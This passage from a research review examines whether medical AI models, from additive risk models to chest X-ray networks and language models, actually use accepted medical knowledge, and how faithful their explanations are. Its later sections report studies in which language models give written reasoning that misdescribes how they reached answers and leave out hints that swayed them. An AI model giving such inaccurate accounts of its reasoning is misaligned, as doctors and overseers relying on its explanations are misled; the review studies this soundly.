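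Constraining a model to follow a medical belief can prevent it from learning where that belief is wrong. For example, a model required to predict higher risk as creatinine rises could not learn that risk falls as creatinine rises among people who need dialysis for sudden kidney failure.

### When the error moves to another feature

In *Monotone models*, a GitHub discussion of software for training additive models, the developers report that models constrained during training tend to use correlated features to get around the constraints. If risk can't fall as one feature rises, training can shift that decrease to the curve of another feature that rises at the same time. The developers suggest that it may be better to correct the curve after training.

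Correlated features also make it harder to edit the model afterwards. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every patient with asthma has an inhaler on record and nobody else does, and that these patients' scores are 0.5 lower than other patients' in the data. The model can divide this effect between the two features in any way that adds up to −0.5.

| Asthma term | Inhaler term | Total for a patient with asthma | Total after deleting the asthma term |
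|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

All four models make identical predictions until someone edits them. Deleting the asthma term repairs the first model, partly repairs the second and has no effect on the third. In the fourth, the asthma term raises the predicted risk, as a doctor would expect, so she would have no reason to change it. If a developer deleted the term, the model would predict even lower risk for asthma patients than before.

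Deleting asthma from the data before training doesn't solve the problem, because the inhaler term would then take the whole −0.5. Caruana advises developers to leave suspicious features in, train the model on them, and edit it afterwards. The asthma effect may then appear where a doctor will look for it, but part of it could still be in other terms, such as those for wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are both in the real pneumonia data.

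*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) shows that the correlation doesn't have to be perfect. Zhang and colleagues generated data in which three features directly affected the outcome and trained an additive model on those three. They then trained a second model, replacing one of the three with a feature that had helped to produce it. The typical error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, about as much as it varied between training runs. A researcher who saw only the second model would have no reason to think it had the wrong feature. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several models that predict about equally well instead of one. A doctor who saw the asthma effect move from feature to feature would at least know not to trust a single edit.

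GAM Changer helps somewhat here by listing the features most closely associated with the patients an edit affects. In the invented example, the inhaler would be at the top of the list. The user would still have to open the inhaler curve and work out that it contains the same fault.

Editing a model can also erase useful information. Lengerich and colleagues treat odd curves as clues about care. Because risk falls at very high creatinine levels, they suggest that patients with somewhat lower levels might also benefit from more dialysis. A hospital that forced the creatinine curve to rise would have a safer model for deciding whom to treat, but the edited curve would no longer contain that clue, so the hospital should keep a copy of the original model.

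### How well doctors find faulty curves

Editing depends on doctors noticing what is wrong, and little research has tested whether they can. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (2020), Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues gave 12 doctors at a German university hospital eight graphs from a model that predicts death in hospital. Four were curves for single features and four were heat maps for pairs of features. The researchers had chosen half of the graphs for contradicting medical knowledge.

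The doctors could mostly read the graphs. They correctly judged 83% of yes-or-no statements about them, such as whether risk rises once breathing rate passes a given level. Guessing would score 50%. They typically rated themselves "certain" that they understood the graphs.

The researchers also asked the doctors whether each graph should stay in the model, and their agreement was close to chance. They scored 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If all 12 had kept the four sound graphs and rejected the four faulty ones, they would have scored 1. The researchers attribute the disagreement to doctors' different standards. Some rejected anything that didn't reflect their medical knowledge, while others kept most graphs and planned to treat the output with caution.

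The study was small, with twelve doctors and eight graphs, and the participants' only training was a ten-minute video. They also worked alone. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a second study at the same hospital, in which two senior physicians and the model's developer worked together. The model predicted which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. The group discussed all 85 of its terms in four hours, or about three minutes each.

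They found problems with 33 terms and removed 18. Their most useful discovery was probably about a blood-clotting test. In 2019 the hospital had changed how it measured clotting, so five curves the model had learned from earlier records no longer applied. People who worked there recognised the problem, which a check against textbooks would have missed. The team also removed a curve for haematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells. It showed high risk in a narrow band and low risk on both sides, whereas doctors would expect risk to increase as the level falls.

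The removals did little harm to the model's accuracy. With 80 single-feature curves, the model had an AUC of 0.681, which fell to 0.646 when the developers added five pair terms. The doctors then removed 13 of the curves and all five pair terms, which they found too hard to interpret, and the AUC rose to 0.680. Little of this increase can be credited to the doctors' judgement, because the AUC had been almost the same with all 80 curves and no pair terms.

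The team openly said that the process felt uncertain. Most curves had some flaw, and the physicians struggled to decide how bad a curve had to be before they removed it. Of the 13 terms they marked as contradicting medical knowledge, they removed only six for that reason. They kept an age curve even though nobody could explain its peak at 60. They also noticed that they made up explanations for curves without clear evidence and trusted the model more when a curve was harder to understand. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that a different team would have removed different terms.

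In the usual telling of the asthma story, doctors saw a strange effect and thought of a convincing reason for it. This makes the habit of making up explanations a particular worry, because a good doctor can probably think of a reason for almost any curve, including one that is pure noise. With their intensive care data, Lengerich and colleagues also checked whether the records showed a change in treatment where the risk changed direction. When such records exist, checking them is a much better test than relying on a plausible explanation.

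They also automated part of the search. One test detects sudden jumps by replacing a short stretch of a curve with a straight line and measuring how much worse the model then fits the data. The other detects places where risk stops rising and starts to fall. It ignores dips in the middle of a curve, because these usually mark a healthy range. These tests would have flagged the creatinine curve without manual inspection. They would have missed asthma, because a yes-or-no feature has only two values and therefore no curve to test, so someone still has to recognize that its effect has the wrong sign.

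## Checking what image and language models have learned

Doctors could object to the asthma term in the pneumonia model because the data had a variable called asthma, but an X-ray has no named variables. When a developer shrinks an X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, the network receives 89,401 brightness values, and none of them stands for an enlarged heart. The heart covers thousands of pixels, and a small shift in the patient's position changes which ones. In text, the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. In a radiology report, "large effusion" means that an effusion is present, while "no effusion" means that it is absent. A network has to build its own features from pixels or words, and those features have no names. For these models, "feature" therefore also means a pattern that the network has learned to detect.

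The usual explanation of an image model is a heatmap, which colours each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output, as Jin and colleagues describe. A heatmap shows where in the image the network responded but not what it responded to. A bright patch over the heart could reflect the heart's size or a pacemaker.

### When the image gives away more than the disease

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 chest X-rays from a referral hospital, where 30% of patients have pneumonia, and 1,000 from a screening clinic, where 2% do. Each site prints its own marker in the corner of the image. A network that detects only the marker will have an AUC of 0.76 on the pooled images, because 300 of the 320 pneumonia cases come from the hospital and 980 of the 1,680 other images come from the clinic. Within either site, its AUC is 0.5. Researchers call this a shortcut. Testing on pooled held-out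 images from the same two sites won't reveal it, because those images carry the same markers.

Real models also respond to how an image was made. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) tested a model that grades prostate cancer on 323 biopsy slides, each scanned on three makes of scanner. The tissue was identical, so any change in grade had to come from the imaging. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), the model's grades for the Grundium and Leica scans agreed at 0.87, but its grades for the Hamamatsu and Leica scans agreed at only 0.74. Three pathologists put one biopsy in the most aggressive grade group. The model did the same with the Leica and Grundium scans but chose a lower group with the Hamamatsu scan.

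This problem is milder than relying on a marker, because the Hamamatsu images seem to have made the model's grading worse without giving it a false clue. But a model this sensitive to the scanner could learn a shortcut if its training data came from two hospitals with different scanners and different cancer rates.

### Naming the findings before the diagnosis

A concept bottleneck model forces the network to go through named clinical findings. One part, g, turns the image x into a list of findings, and another part, h, turns the findings into a diagnosis:

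diagnosis = h(g(x))

In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026) built a concept bottleneck model from 40,083 chest X-rays and their written reports. They used a radiologist's list of phrases to search the reports for 11 findings, such as consolidation, an enlarged heart and absent lung markings. They then trained a network to predict these findings from the image alone. The second part of the model uses the predicted findings to estimate the probability of five diseases and of a sixth label, "no relevant finding".

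The second part works from disease to finding, as a textbook does. The probability that finding k appears is

P(finding k) = 1 − (1 − λₖ) × Π (1 − ηⱼₖ)

where λₖ is the chance of seeing the finding without any of the diseases, ηⱼₖ is the strength of the link from disease j, and the product runs over the diseases the patient has. The model then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from findings to diseases.

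In an invented example, opacities (cloudy areas) appear in 5% of patients with none of the diseases, the link from pneumonia has a strength of 0.6 and the link from heart failure 0.4, and 10% of patients have pneumonia. If an X-ray shows opacities and the patient has no other disease, the probability of pneumonia rises from 10% to 58%. If the patient definitely has heart failure, it rises only to 17% because, as a doctor would also reason, heart failure already accounts for the opacities.

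A radiologist chose which findings could be linked to which labels, allowing 21 of the 66 possible pairs. Training could adjust the strength of those links but not add others. Rafferty and colleagues compared this version with three alternatives.

| How the model reaches a diagnosis | AUC |
|---|---|
| Findings, then links that the radiologist allowed | 0.797 |
| Findings, then links learned freely from the data | 0.763 |
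| Findings, then a decision tree | 0.736 |
| Straight from the image | 0.683 |

Building in medical knowledge improved accuracy here. However, the researchers extracted both the findings and the diagnoses from the same reports by matching phrases, which probably favours a model that reaches its diagnosis through the findings. One of the 11 findings is "infection", which is already close to a diagnosis of pneumonia. The score of 0.683 is low enough that a better network might do well without the findings.

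A doctor can check all 21 links against what she knows, so the second part of the model is as transparent as CURB-65. The first part is still an ordinary neural network. She can see that it reported an enlarged heart, but not whether it based that finding on the outline of the heart or on a marker in the corner of the image.

She also has to know how the software chooses which findings to display. For an X-ray with a mass near the root of the lung, all three versions that display findings predicted suspected cancer, but each displayed a different pair of findings as its explanation. The decision-tree version lists the two most probable findings, whether or not the tree used them.

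Experts may also disagree about the findings themselves. *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model that 54 pathologists from ten countries helped to build. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape of its glands, from pattern 3 to the most aggressive, pattern 5. One pathologist drafted a vocabulary for these shapes and a panel of nine revised it. Then 47 pathologists outlined the shapes on 1,015 small tissue samples, with three pathologists per sample.

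Agreement within these groups of three on which patterns were present ranged from 0.23 to a perfect 1.00. Mittmann and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict what share of the pathologists would choose each label. Its maps overlapped slightly more with the pathologists' maps than did those of a network trained directly on the grades (0.713 against 0.691, where 1 is perfect overlap). Predicting these shares seems sensible when experts apply medical knowledge inconsistently, though the model's labels can reflect the profession's views and still differ from those of the pathologist using it.

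### Information that leaks past the named findings

The named findings in a concept bottleneck can explain its diagnosis only if they carry no information beyond what their names describe. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines leakage as information about the diagnosis that passes through the findings but is absent from their true labels.

Leakage is possible because the first part usually passes on probabilities instead of a yes or no. Suppose it gives enlarged hearts a probability of 0.95 on X-rays with the referral hospital's marker and 0.85 on those with the clinic's. Both count as "enlarged heart", so a test of the findings would show no mistakes, but the second part can still use the difference to identify the patient's site. Rafferty and colleagues' model also passes on probabilities, although they trained its first part only to predict findings, and that training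 doesn't reward it for including other information.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about the diagnosis from leakage about other findings, as when the number for "enlarged heart" also reveals fluid around the lungs. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a non-medical example of a model that labels people in photographs as male and stores the name of a basketball team in a concept called "young". It also explains that leakage is hard to notice because it does not directly harm the model's performance.

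Developers can test for leakage by shuffling the labels for the findings among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or the diagnosis, so if the model still predicts the diagnosis better than chance, information must be leaking. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports no sign of leakage in its own design, but strong leakage in an existing design that uses continuous values for the findings in its final step. A hospital should ask for this test before it treats a list of findings as the full reason for a diagnosis.

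### Looking for medical concepts inside a trained network

Researchers can also search an already trained network for medical concepts. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept from the network's internal numbers. Zafeiriou and colleagues worked with a large network trained on pathology images, which represents each patch of tissue, about 0.03 mm across, as 1,536 numbers. They used logistic regression to detect pattern 5 from these numbers and tested it on 101 new tissue samples. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.97, depending on which of six pathologists they treated as correct.

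A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to reach a grade. Similarly, a hospital may record a patient's eye colour without basing any treatment on it.

A sparse autoencoder searches more broadly. It rewrites the 1,536 numbers for a patch, x, as a sum of ingredients:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₂₀₄₈d₂₀₄₈

Each d is a direction that is the same for every patch, and each z is the amount of that direction in this patch. Training makes the sum as close to x as possible while allowing only about 48 of the 2,048 amounts to be above zero. Because each patch can use so few directions, the autoencoder tends to learn one for each recurring pattern, and these directions are its features.

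To name the features, Zafeiriou and colleagues used 812 of the samples that Mittmann and colleagues' pathologists had outlined. They named a feature after a gland shape if it helped predict how many pathologists had outlined that shape. This named 69 features and left 1,979 unnamed. The same training adjusted the features to fit the outlines, so the pathologists' concepts were partly trained into the autoencoder rather than only discovered in it.

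A second network then graded the cancer using all 2,048 features. To test whether it relied on the named features, the researchers set them to zero and counted how many patches the network still assigned to each pattern. For comparison, they removed random sets of equally active unnamed features.

| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in patches assigned to the pattern | Change after random removals |
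|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −98% | −10% to +11% |
| 4 | 34 | −49% | −8% to +12% |
| 5 | 20 | −90% | −15% to +31% |

This is better evidence than a heatmap or a probe because the researchers changed something inside the model and saw the grade change. For patterns 3 and 5, the model clearly depends on features that match what pathologists look for. For pattern 4, half of the assignments stayed the same. Zafeiriou and colleagues note that this pattern is the broadest and that one of its gland shapes had no named features. This may fully explain the result, but a shortcut among the unnamed features would produce the same result.

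Some of the feature names are also imprecise. Five features were named after comedonecrosis (dead tissue in the middle of a tumour gland), but only one of them matched comedonecrosis better than it matched any other pattern.

### How much of a larger model people can inspect

*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) examined MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays and, unlike the prostate system, was not designed for inspection. Its language part has 32 layers and 7 billion weights. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the middle layer. GPT-4o, a general language model, then described nearly every feature from examples that did and did not activate it. The researchers scored each description by how well it predicted when the feature would be active in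 new examples.

Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75 out of 1, while 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, the level of random guessing. The clear ones included fluid around the lungs, a twisted or calcified aorta, and the placement of chest tubes. The true share of meaningful features may be higher, because GPT-4o was given only text, not the X-rays, or lower, because no clinician had to agree with the descriptions.

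Bouzid and colleagues then turned up individual features while MAIRA-2 was writing reports. Even for the feature that worked best, only 11.3% of the reports changed only in the intended way. About 35% of reports didn't change at all. One feature seemed to represent telephoning a doctor about an urgent finding, but turning it up added a collapsed lung to one patient's report. So a description can match the cases in which a feature is active without reliably predicting how the feature affects a report.

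*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports the more encouraging finding that just ten features could recover 87.8% of the performance of large medical image models on later tasks. A language model again checked whether the features had clear meanings.

How much of a model a doctor can check varies widely. In a concept bottleneck model, a doctor can check everything after the findings. In the prostate system, a doctor can check 69 features, which account for about 42% of the activity in tumour tissue. In MAIRA-2, a doctor can check a few hundred features in one layer, but most of the processing between X-ray and report remains unseen.

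### What a good answer from a language model can show

A language model can seem to meet clinicians' demand by passing medical exams, holding medical concepts internally, writing out its reasoning, or citing the literature. None of these shows that accepted medical knowledge produced a particular answer.

Language models score well on medical exam questions, but they can get a question right for a poor reason. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. ChatGPT-5 answered 92% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 89% and Claude 4.1 Opus 86%. The paper also cites an earlier experiment that replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". Accuracy fell substantially in every model tested, which suggests that the models had partly relied on familiar pairings of question and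 answer.

Finding a concept inside a model, like probing it successfully, doesn't prove that the model uses that information in a given output. MAIRA-2 has a feature for fluid around the lungs, but doesn't necessarily use it in every report that mentions fluid.

A model's written reasoning can be sound and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from arithmetic. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that it partly used something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and near 60. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as schools teach. A medical model could likewise reach a diagnosis by a shortcut and then give the textbook argument for it, and comparing that argument with a guideline would not reveal the shortcut.

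A citation shows that a source exists and, if someone checks it, that the source supports the answer, but the software may have found the source after the model produced the answer. To test whether the source influenced the answer, one could replace the cited guideline with one that gives the opposite advice. If the answer stays the same, the guideline didn't determine it. If the answer changes, the model may follow any document it receives, including a bad one.

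In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added a single false sentence to medical questions. When the sentence merely asserted a wrong answer and attributed it to an authority, GPT-5.4 became 71 percentage points more likely to choose that answer, compared with 4 points when the sentence attributed it to the patient. It is reasonable to distrust a patient's guess about an exam answer, but the authority gave no evidence either.

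### Whether written reasoning produces the answer

Many developers assume that a model's chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer, shows how it reached that answer. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, the central claims depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. Checking whether the reasoning is medically correct can't show whether it is a true account, because, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out, a model can be complete and correct even when its stated reasoning did not cause its answer. To find out whether it did, researchers have to change something and see what happens.

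Afolabi and colleagues asked each model to quote the words in the question that supported each step of its reasoning. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. They think much of the reasoning was probably written to justify an answer the model already had. The result is weak evidence on its own, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a doctor who had used all of them could still reach it with one missing.

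They also report that blanking out steps helped more often than it harmed, meaning that the share of wrong answers that became right was larger than the share of right answers that became wrong. But ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to begin with, and overall accuracy fell slightly in all three models.

Their experiment with hints is more convincing. When a question included a hint that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases. Barez and colleagues note that such tests can overstate how unfaithful the reasoning is, but an explanation that omits the hint still leaves out what most affected the answer.

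In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited clinical details in the questions, such as changing "acute" to "chronic" or "reports fever" to "does not report fever". Across 11 open models, 72.9% of these edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant part of the reasoning. For example, when a question was changed from acute to chronic mountain sickness, a model still reasoned about the acute form.

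Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that keeping the original answer was defensible in 98.5% of them. It is more worrying that the reasoning so rarely reflected the new detail. Damaging the written reasoning also left accuracy about the same, though the models could still see the question and may have solved it again from scratch. Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer, and stress that this is a weaker criticism than saying it misdescribes what does. The 11 models were small, with 7 to 14 billion weights, so the result may not hold for the most capable models.

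Results from Linzmayer and Elhadad are harder to reconcile with the idea that reasoning is purely decorative. They distinguish the reasoning trace, the long working that a model produces first, from the response that the user sees. The trace often mentioned a false sentence that the response left out. Traces mentioned the false sentence 81% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of sentence, compared with only 7% to 90% for responses.

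They also studied 40 traces in which a small open model had adopted the false answer without mentioning the false sentence that led to it. They cut each trace short, attached the beginning to the same question without that sentence, and let the model finish. As they included more of the trace, the model became more likely to give the false answer. The written reasoning therefore helped produce the answer, even though it omitted the source of the error.

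A second language model, told what to look for, detected 78% of the corrupted answers when it could read an open model's trace, and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. When it could read only the response, it detected at most 32%. The companies that sell the most capable models withhold the full trace, so a doctor who uses one of these models can check only the response.

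## Explanations that convince doctors but misdescribe the model

Feature attributions, heatmaps and a language model's written reasoning can all look medically sound and still misdescribe the model. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that a fluent explanation of this kind may encourage doctors to generalise unsafely to new cases. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, while plausibility is how convincing it looks to someone with medical knowledge. According to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), researchers often confuse the two. Doctors can judge plausibility by looking at an explanation, but few could run the tests on the model needed to judge faithfulness.

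### Four combinations

Suppose a network reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray. A heatmap highlights either a cloudy area of the lung, which is plausible, or the hospital's marker in the corner, which isn't.

| | Heatmap highlights the lung | Heatmap highlights the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The network uses the lung, and the doctor is right to be reassured | The network uses the marker, and the doctor finds the fault |
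| Unfaithful | The network uses the marker, and the doctor misses the fault | The network uses the lung, and the doctor rejects a sound model |

A faithful but implausible explanation is the most useful for finding a fault, because it shows the doctor something true about the model that she didn't expect. For example, the asthma term in the pneumonia model was part of the model itself, so nobody could dismiss it as a bad explanation. Such a surprise may turn out to be medically sound, like the lower risk at high creatinine among dialysis patients, but it gives the doctor something to investigate.

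A plausible but unfaithful explanation is the most dangerous kind because it gives a clinician no reason to look further. If a chart wrongly showed that a hypothetical infection model treats diabetes as raising the risk, she would approve the term she ought to correct. An unfaithful and implausible explanation may lead the hospital to reject a good model, but it at least prompts someone to check.

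*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that comparing explanations with prior knowledge reveals nothing useful about how a model works, because that knowledge is independent of the model. This goes slightly too far, because the comparison's value depends on how faithful the explanation method is to the model. If the method is known to be faithful, the comparison is very informative.

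### Heatmaps that highlight the right place

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heatmap methods on networks that detect pneumonia or a collapsed lung. They scored each map by how well it matched the area already marked as diseased, where 1 is a perfect match. For pneumonia, the best method, XRAI, scored 0.52.

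The researchers then replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This erased everything the network had learned, so a faithful map should change completely. XRAI's maps from before and after were still more alike than maps of two different patients typically are. The maps matched the disease better when the network was intact, so they carried some information about what the network had learned, but much of their appearance must have come from something else.

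A heatmap can also look right because pneumonia tends to appear in similar places. Arun and colleagues averaged the marked areas from their training and validation images into a single map, which they used for every patient. This map scored 0.47, better than seven of the eight heatmap methods, without using the network. *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* still warns that convincing heatmaps are not evidence that a model is clinically valid.

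Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately created faulty networks. In one case, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of prepubescent children so that a network estimating bone age would learn to rely on the tag. When an image contained the tag, feature attributions could reveal this reliance, but without the tag they could not reliably distinguish the faulty network from a sound one. Some attributions also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it, making them both unfaithful and implausible.

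A user therefore has to suspect a particular shortcut and choose an image that contains it. Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to assess models that identify dog breeds. None of the explanation methods helped participants detect a shortcut unless the researchers had warned them about it. The participants weren't doctors, but doctors would presumably find an unfamiliar shortcut no easier to spot.

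### An experiment with doctors, students and butterflies

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's trust in an explanation depends on its faithfulness to the model or its agreement with what they already know. They recruited 22 computer science students and 22 doctors drawn from the radiologists at one hospital and all the doctors at an eye and ear hospital.

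Everyone did three tasks. The medical task was to distinguish pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and the researchers did not teach anyone how to do this. The other two tasks were controls. The researchers taught only the students to distinguish male from female monarch butterflies, which made the students the experts in that task. For the other control, the researchers taught both groups to distinguish monarchs from viceroys, a similar species.

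Each task had four images. Participants classified an image themselves, then saw an explanation of a model's prediction and imagined advising a company or regulator on whether to use the model. Their answers ranged from reject (−2) to recommend (+2). Each explanation had a highlighted area, in a sensible or irrelevant place, and a faithfulness score that was either very low or very high, such as 0.05 or 0.95. The score is defined as

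F = P(|f(x′) − g(x′)| < δ)

where x′ is a slightly altered copy of the input, f is the model, g is a simple model that serves as the explanation, and δ is the largest difference that still counts as similar. A score of 0.95 means that f and g give similar outputs for 95% of the altered copies.

The table shows how much the average rating rose when the highlighted area agreed with expert knowledge and when the faithfulness score was high.

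| Group and task | Gain from agreement, high score | Gain from agreement, low score | Gain from high score, sensible area | Gain from high score, irrelevant area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, X-rays | 0.23 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Doctors, butterfly sex (untaught) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Students, butterfly sex (taught) | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

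Doctors' trust clearly followed agreement with their medical knowledge. One wrote that the heatmaps were "more important than any F value stats". The students behaved in much the same way once they had been taught about butterflies, and both groups did so on the task they had both been taught. Expertise in the subject therefore seems to matter more than being a doctor.

The gain of 1.81 in the doctors' ratings was reasonable, because when an explanation is faithful, a model that uses the right part of the lung deserves a better rating. The gain of 1.11 is harder to defend. An explanation with a score of 0.05 gives almost no information about the model, so the area it highlights shouldn't affect the rating.

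The evidence that laypeople follow faithfulness is weaker. None of the students' gains on the X-ray task was statistically significant. The only significant effect of faithfulness among laypeople was the gain of 0.80 among untaught doctors judging butterflies. A high faithfulness score means that the explanation describes the model well, but the model may still be bad, so Han and colleagues are too generous when they say that laypeople correctly focus on faithfulness.

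The doctors may not have ignored the score either. Their gain of 0.82 had a p-value of 0.0026, which narrowly missed significance after correction for 36 tests. The corrected threshold should be about 0.0014 (0.05 divided by 36), although the paper gives it as 0.0001.

The groups were small, and the researchers shrank them further by analysing only experts who had classified all four images correctly and laypeople who had classified all four incorrectly. They also drew the highlighted areas by hand and made up the scores, so the explanations were more clearly good or bad than real ones usually are. Participants believed that every model was 97% accurate, so the experiment can't show how doctors would weigh a plausible explanation against poor performance. When asked whether they preferred accurate or interpretable models in medicine, 12 of 21 doctors said it depends.

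### Why two methods can explain one prediction differently

Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose a model adds 0.01 × (sodium − 140)² to a patient's risk score, and this term averages 0.52 across all patients. For a patient with a sodium level of 145, the term is 0.25. SHAP subtracts the average and gives sodium −0.27, so sodium appears protective. A gradient method measures how the score would change if sodium rose slightly. It gives +0.10 per unit, so sodium appears harmful.

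*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all approximate a complicated model with a simple one around a single case. The methods differ in which altered copies of the case they use and how they measure error. The paper also proves that an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in another, unless the model is simple enough for the explanation to reproduce exactly.

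Correlated features add to the disagreement between explanations. Brankovic, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* that vital signs depend on one another, so different models may pick different ones to represent the same deterioration. When explanations differ across models, some of the disagreement may therefore come from the features the models use rather than from how they are explained.

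Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, compared explanations of several models that predict when a hospital patient will deteriorate. The explanations gave the same most important factor for 84% of patients, but the same top three for fewer than 3%. Results from other studies vary widely. *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* found that two explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, ranked the same three features highest, while in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* they shared between one and four of their top five. In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the highest correlation between any two methods' rankings was only 0.11.

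Brankovic, Cook and colleagues also checked whether the top factor in an explanation matched the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm. Among correct predictions, the two matched 48% of the time for boosted trees explained with SHAP, and 69% or 73% of the time for a neural network, depending on the method. These rates measure how well an explanation anticipated the patient's problem, not how faithfully it described the model. The trees' top factor was often length of stay, which can't trigger an alarm, but the model may have relied on it.

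### How intensive care staff responded to disagreement

In their Australian interviews, Rahman and colleagues used a tool from the same line of research. For one patient, the main factor in the first explanation was the vital sign that triggered the alarm, but that sign was not among the three factors in the second. For another patient, both explanations included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

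The staff took such conflicts calmly, largely because they would not act on an explanation alone. Twelve of the 14 said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and consider the wider situation. Three said different explanations could lead to the same decision, and one senior doctor compared this with reaching the same conclusion from different evidence. However, three participants worried that ambiguous factors could cause confusion.

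This calm response makes sense if a doctor treats an explanation as a suggestion about what to examine, since she can check the patient's breathing whether or not the model used it. It makes less sense if she uses the explanation to judge the model. A neonatal doctor preferred one explanation because "it fits with my ground truth", which is a test of plausibility. Another senior doctor said a plausible explanation would make them rethink their own view. That could be harmful if the prediction were wrong, but every alert in the study was correct. Rahman and colleagues recommend testing plausible predictions that conflict with what clinicians expect.

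### Why an explanation is weaker evidence than the model itself

Suppose that one in five pneumonia networks relies on a shortcut, and that a heatmap method highlights the lung for 95% of sound networks but also for 60% of faulty ones. By Bayes' rule, a map that highlights the lung should lower a doctor's estimate that the network is faulty only from 20% to 14%. A map that doesn't should raise it to 67%. If the method never highlighted the lung for a faulty network, a map that did so would lower the estimate to zero.

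An additive model's curves show exactly how it makes predictions, because the model calculates each prediction from them. A doctor can still misread the curves or miss a fault that has moved to another feature, but with a black box there is also a risk that the explanation misdescribes the model.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, proved that better explanation methods can't fully remove this problem. They call an explanation informative if knowing it, in addition to the model's type and its prediction for one patient, narrows the possible patterns of predictions for a random sample of other patients. SHAP values, even when calculated exactly, are not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because trees with the same values for one patient can still make different predictions for others. They are informative for sufficiently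 shallow trees.

The proof allows for models far more complicated than a hospital is likely to use. Günther and colleagues also note that extra information about a model's simplicity or stability can make explanations informative again. But a doctor who sees only a SHAP chart doesn't have that information, so the chart's agreement with medical knowledge is weaker evidence than the same agreement in a model she can read directly.

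Measuring an explanation's faithfulness to the model only partly solves this problem. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) trained a simple linear surrogate for a neural network that assigns billing codes to hospital discharge summaries. The surrogate reproduced the network's yes-or-no decisions with an AUC of 0.98. An automated stand-in for a clinician rated 65 of the surrogate's 99 explanations informative, compared with 48 of the network's own. The surrogate's explanations were more convincing, but like any surrogate, it may match the network's outputs without relying on the same words.

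### When plausibility is all a doctor has

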